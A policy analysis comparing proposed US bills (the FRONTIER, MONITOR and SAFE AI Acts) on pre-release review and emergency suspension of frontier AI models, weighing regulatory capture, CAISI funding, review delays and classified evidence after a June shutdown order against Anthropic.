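Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and private verification organizations would assess the models. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Under the act, Fable 5 would have needed approval before its launch on June 9, so the government could have intervened earlier than it could with an emergency order. But Amazon found the bypass after the launch, so approval alone would not have prevented the dispute, and officials would still have needed a way to suspend an approved model.

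Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary could also issue emergency halting orders, which is the part of the draft most relevant to a model already on sale. This emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, officials could use the power without most of the testing system meant to inform their decisions.

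| Proposal | A model already released | Procedure | Effect on export-control letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce can suspend or restrict all or part of its use | Provisional order, hearing, final order, then court review | Replaces them when the ground is imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | The government can block dangerous models, though approval mainly comes before release | Private assessment and government approval | No replacement clause in Hashim and colleagues' account |
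| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Emergency halting orders | Tests by government evaluators against federal standards, mostly after 18 months | No replacement clause in Hashim and colleagues' account |

Courts rarely assume that a new law implicitly repeals an old one. Unless the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act expressly limit the Commerce Department's export powers, Lutnick or a successor would probably keep the option of sending letters like the one in June. A developer could then get a license under the MONITOR Act and still receive a letter like Anthropic's three days later.

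### Capture, favoritism and money

Opponents of a review agency worry that the companies it regulates will come to control it, or that politicians will use it against companies they dislike. Rasser answers that the June shutdown was already a case of capture, since a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to it. He proposes fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, unclassified findings, conflict-of-interest rules, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. He concludes that his proposed agency would carry "strictly less" risk of capture than the current system.

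That goes too far, because companies could influence a permanent agency over many years and many models, whereas a phone call to a minister works only occasionally. His safeguards against favoritism are sensible, but the July FRONTIER Act largely lacks them. It gives its emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, who appoints a new Under Secretary for AI security and has to consult that official, but doesn't need their agreement. If critics are right that officials singled out Anthropic, the bill would leave the same decision with the same cabinet member, though he would have to justify it.

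Funding is a more immediate problem. Rasser puts CAISI's total funding since 2024 at about $30 million and cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped center would need about $84 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the effectiveness of a review requirement depends on CAISI's capacity. If CAISI can't keep up, either reviews will be delayed or officials will approve models without examining them seriously.

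The Institute for Security and Technology also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach, which would avoid having developers pay their own assessors but would need even more government staff.

### Delay

Rasser thinks a 30-day review is a smaller burden than the risk of a sudden shutdown. Much of the review would overlap with developers' own tests, and they could plan for the rest. But a review happens at every launch, while an order like the one in June may never happen again. If reviews delayed four launches a year by ten days each, a developer would lose 40 days, more than twice the length of the June shutdown.

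A one-day delay does much less harm than a one-day shutdown, though, because customers keep the old model during a delay. In the June shutdown, they lost a model they had already started building into their work. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much time a review adds, and nobody has yet measured that for a mandatory American review.

Graylin and Rosenwasser cite China as evidence that an industry can move quickly even when models are reviewed before release. Developers there must pass a security assessment and register before offering a model to the public, and more than 700 large models had completed this process by the end of 2025. This shows that a government can process many models without stopping development. It is weaker evidence about a 30-day search for hacking abilities, because China's assessments also enforce content controls, and the count doesn't show how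 thoroughly officials tested each model.

Some companies object to the access itself. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the audits and data sharing in an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan could expose trade secrets. The July bill would let developers remove these from published reports, but they would still have to show them to the assessors and, on request, the government.

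### Speed and secrecy

Kessler had a point when he told Congress that more regulation does not equal more national security, since testing can be poor even when there are many rules. But at the same hearing he said he expected the government to write more rules on frontier model releases. His first remark is therefore a reason to ask whether a particular rule would work, but a weak argument for leaving the matter to private letters.

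A better argument for executive discretion is that officials sometimes have to act within hours, on information they can't reveal. The July FRONTIER Act deals fairly well with the need for speed. A provisional order takes effect when the Secretary serves it, and in a true emergency he can skip the notice, so officials could act almost as quickly as they did with the June 12 letter.

The bill handles secrecy less well. The Secretary can keep a provisional order unpublished, remove sensitive passages from a final one and give Congress a classified annex. But if the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must give it "all information on which the Secretary relied", and the hearing clause makes no exception for classified evidence.

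Suppose the government had learned from a spy in Beijing that a Chinese intelligence unit was using Mythos 5. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to either endanger the spy by showing Anthropic the spy's report or defend the order without it. He might well go back to an export-control letter, citing diversion to foreign military intelligence. Congress could make that less tempting by letting company lawyers with security clearances see the evidence on the developer's behalf.
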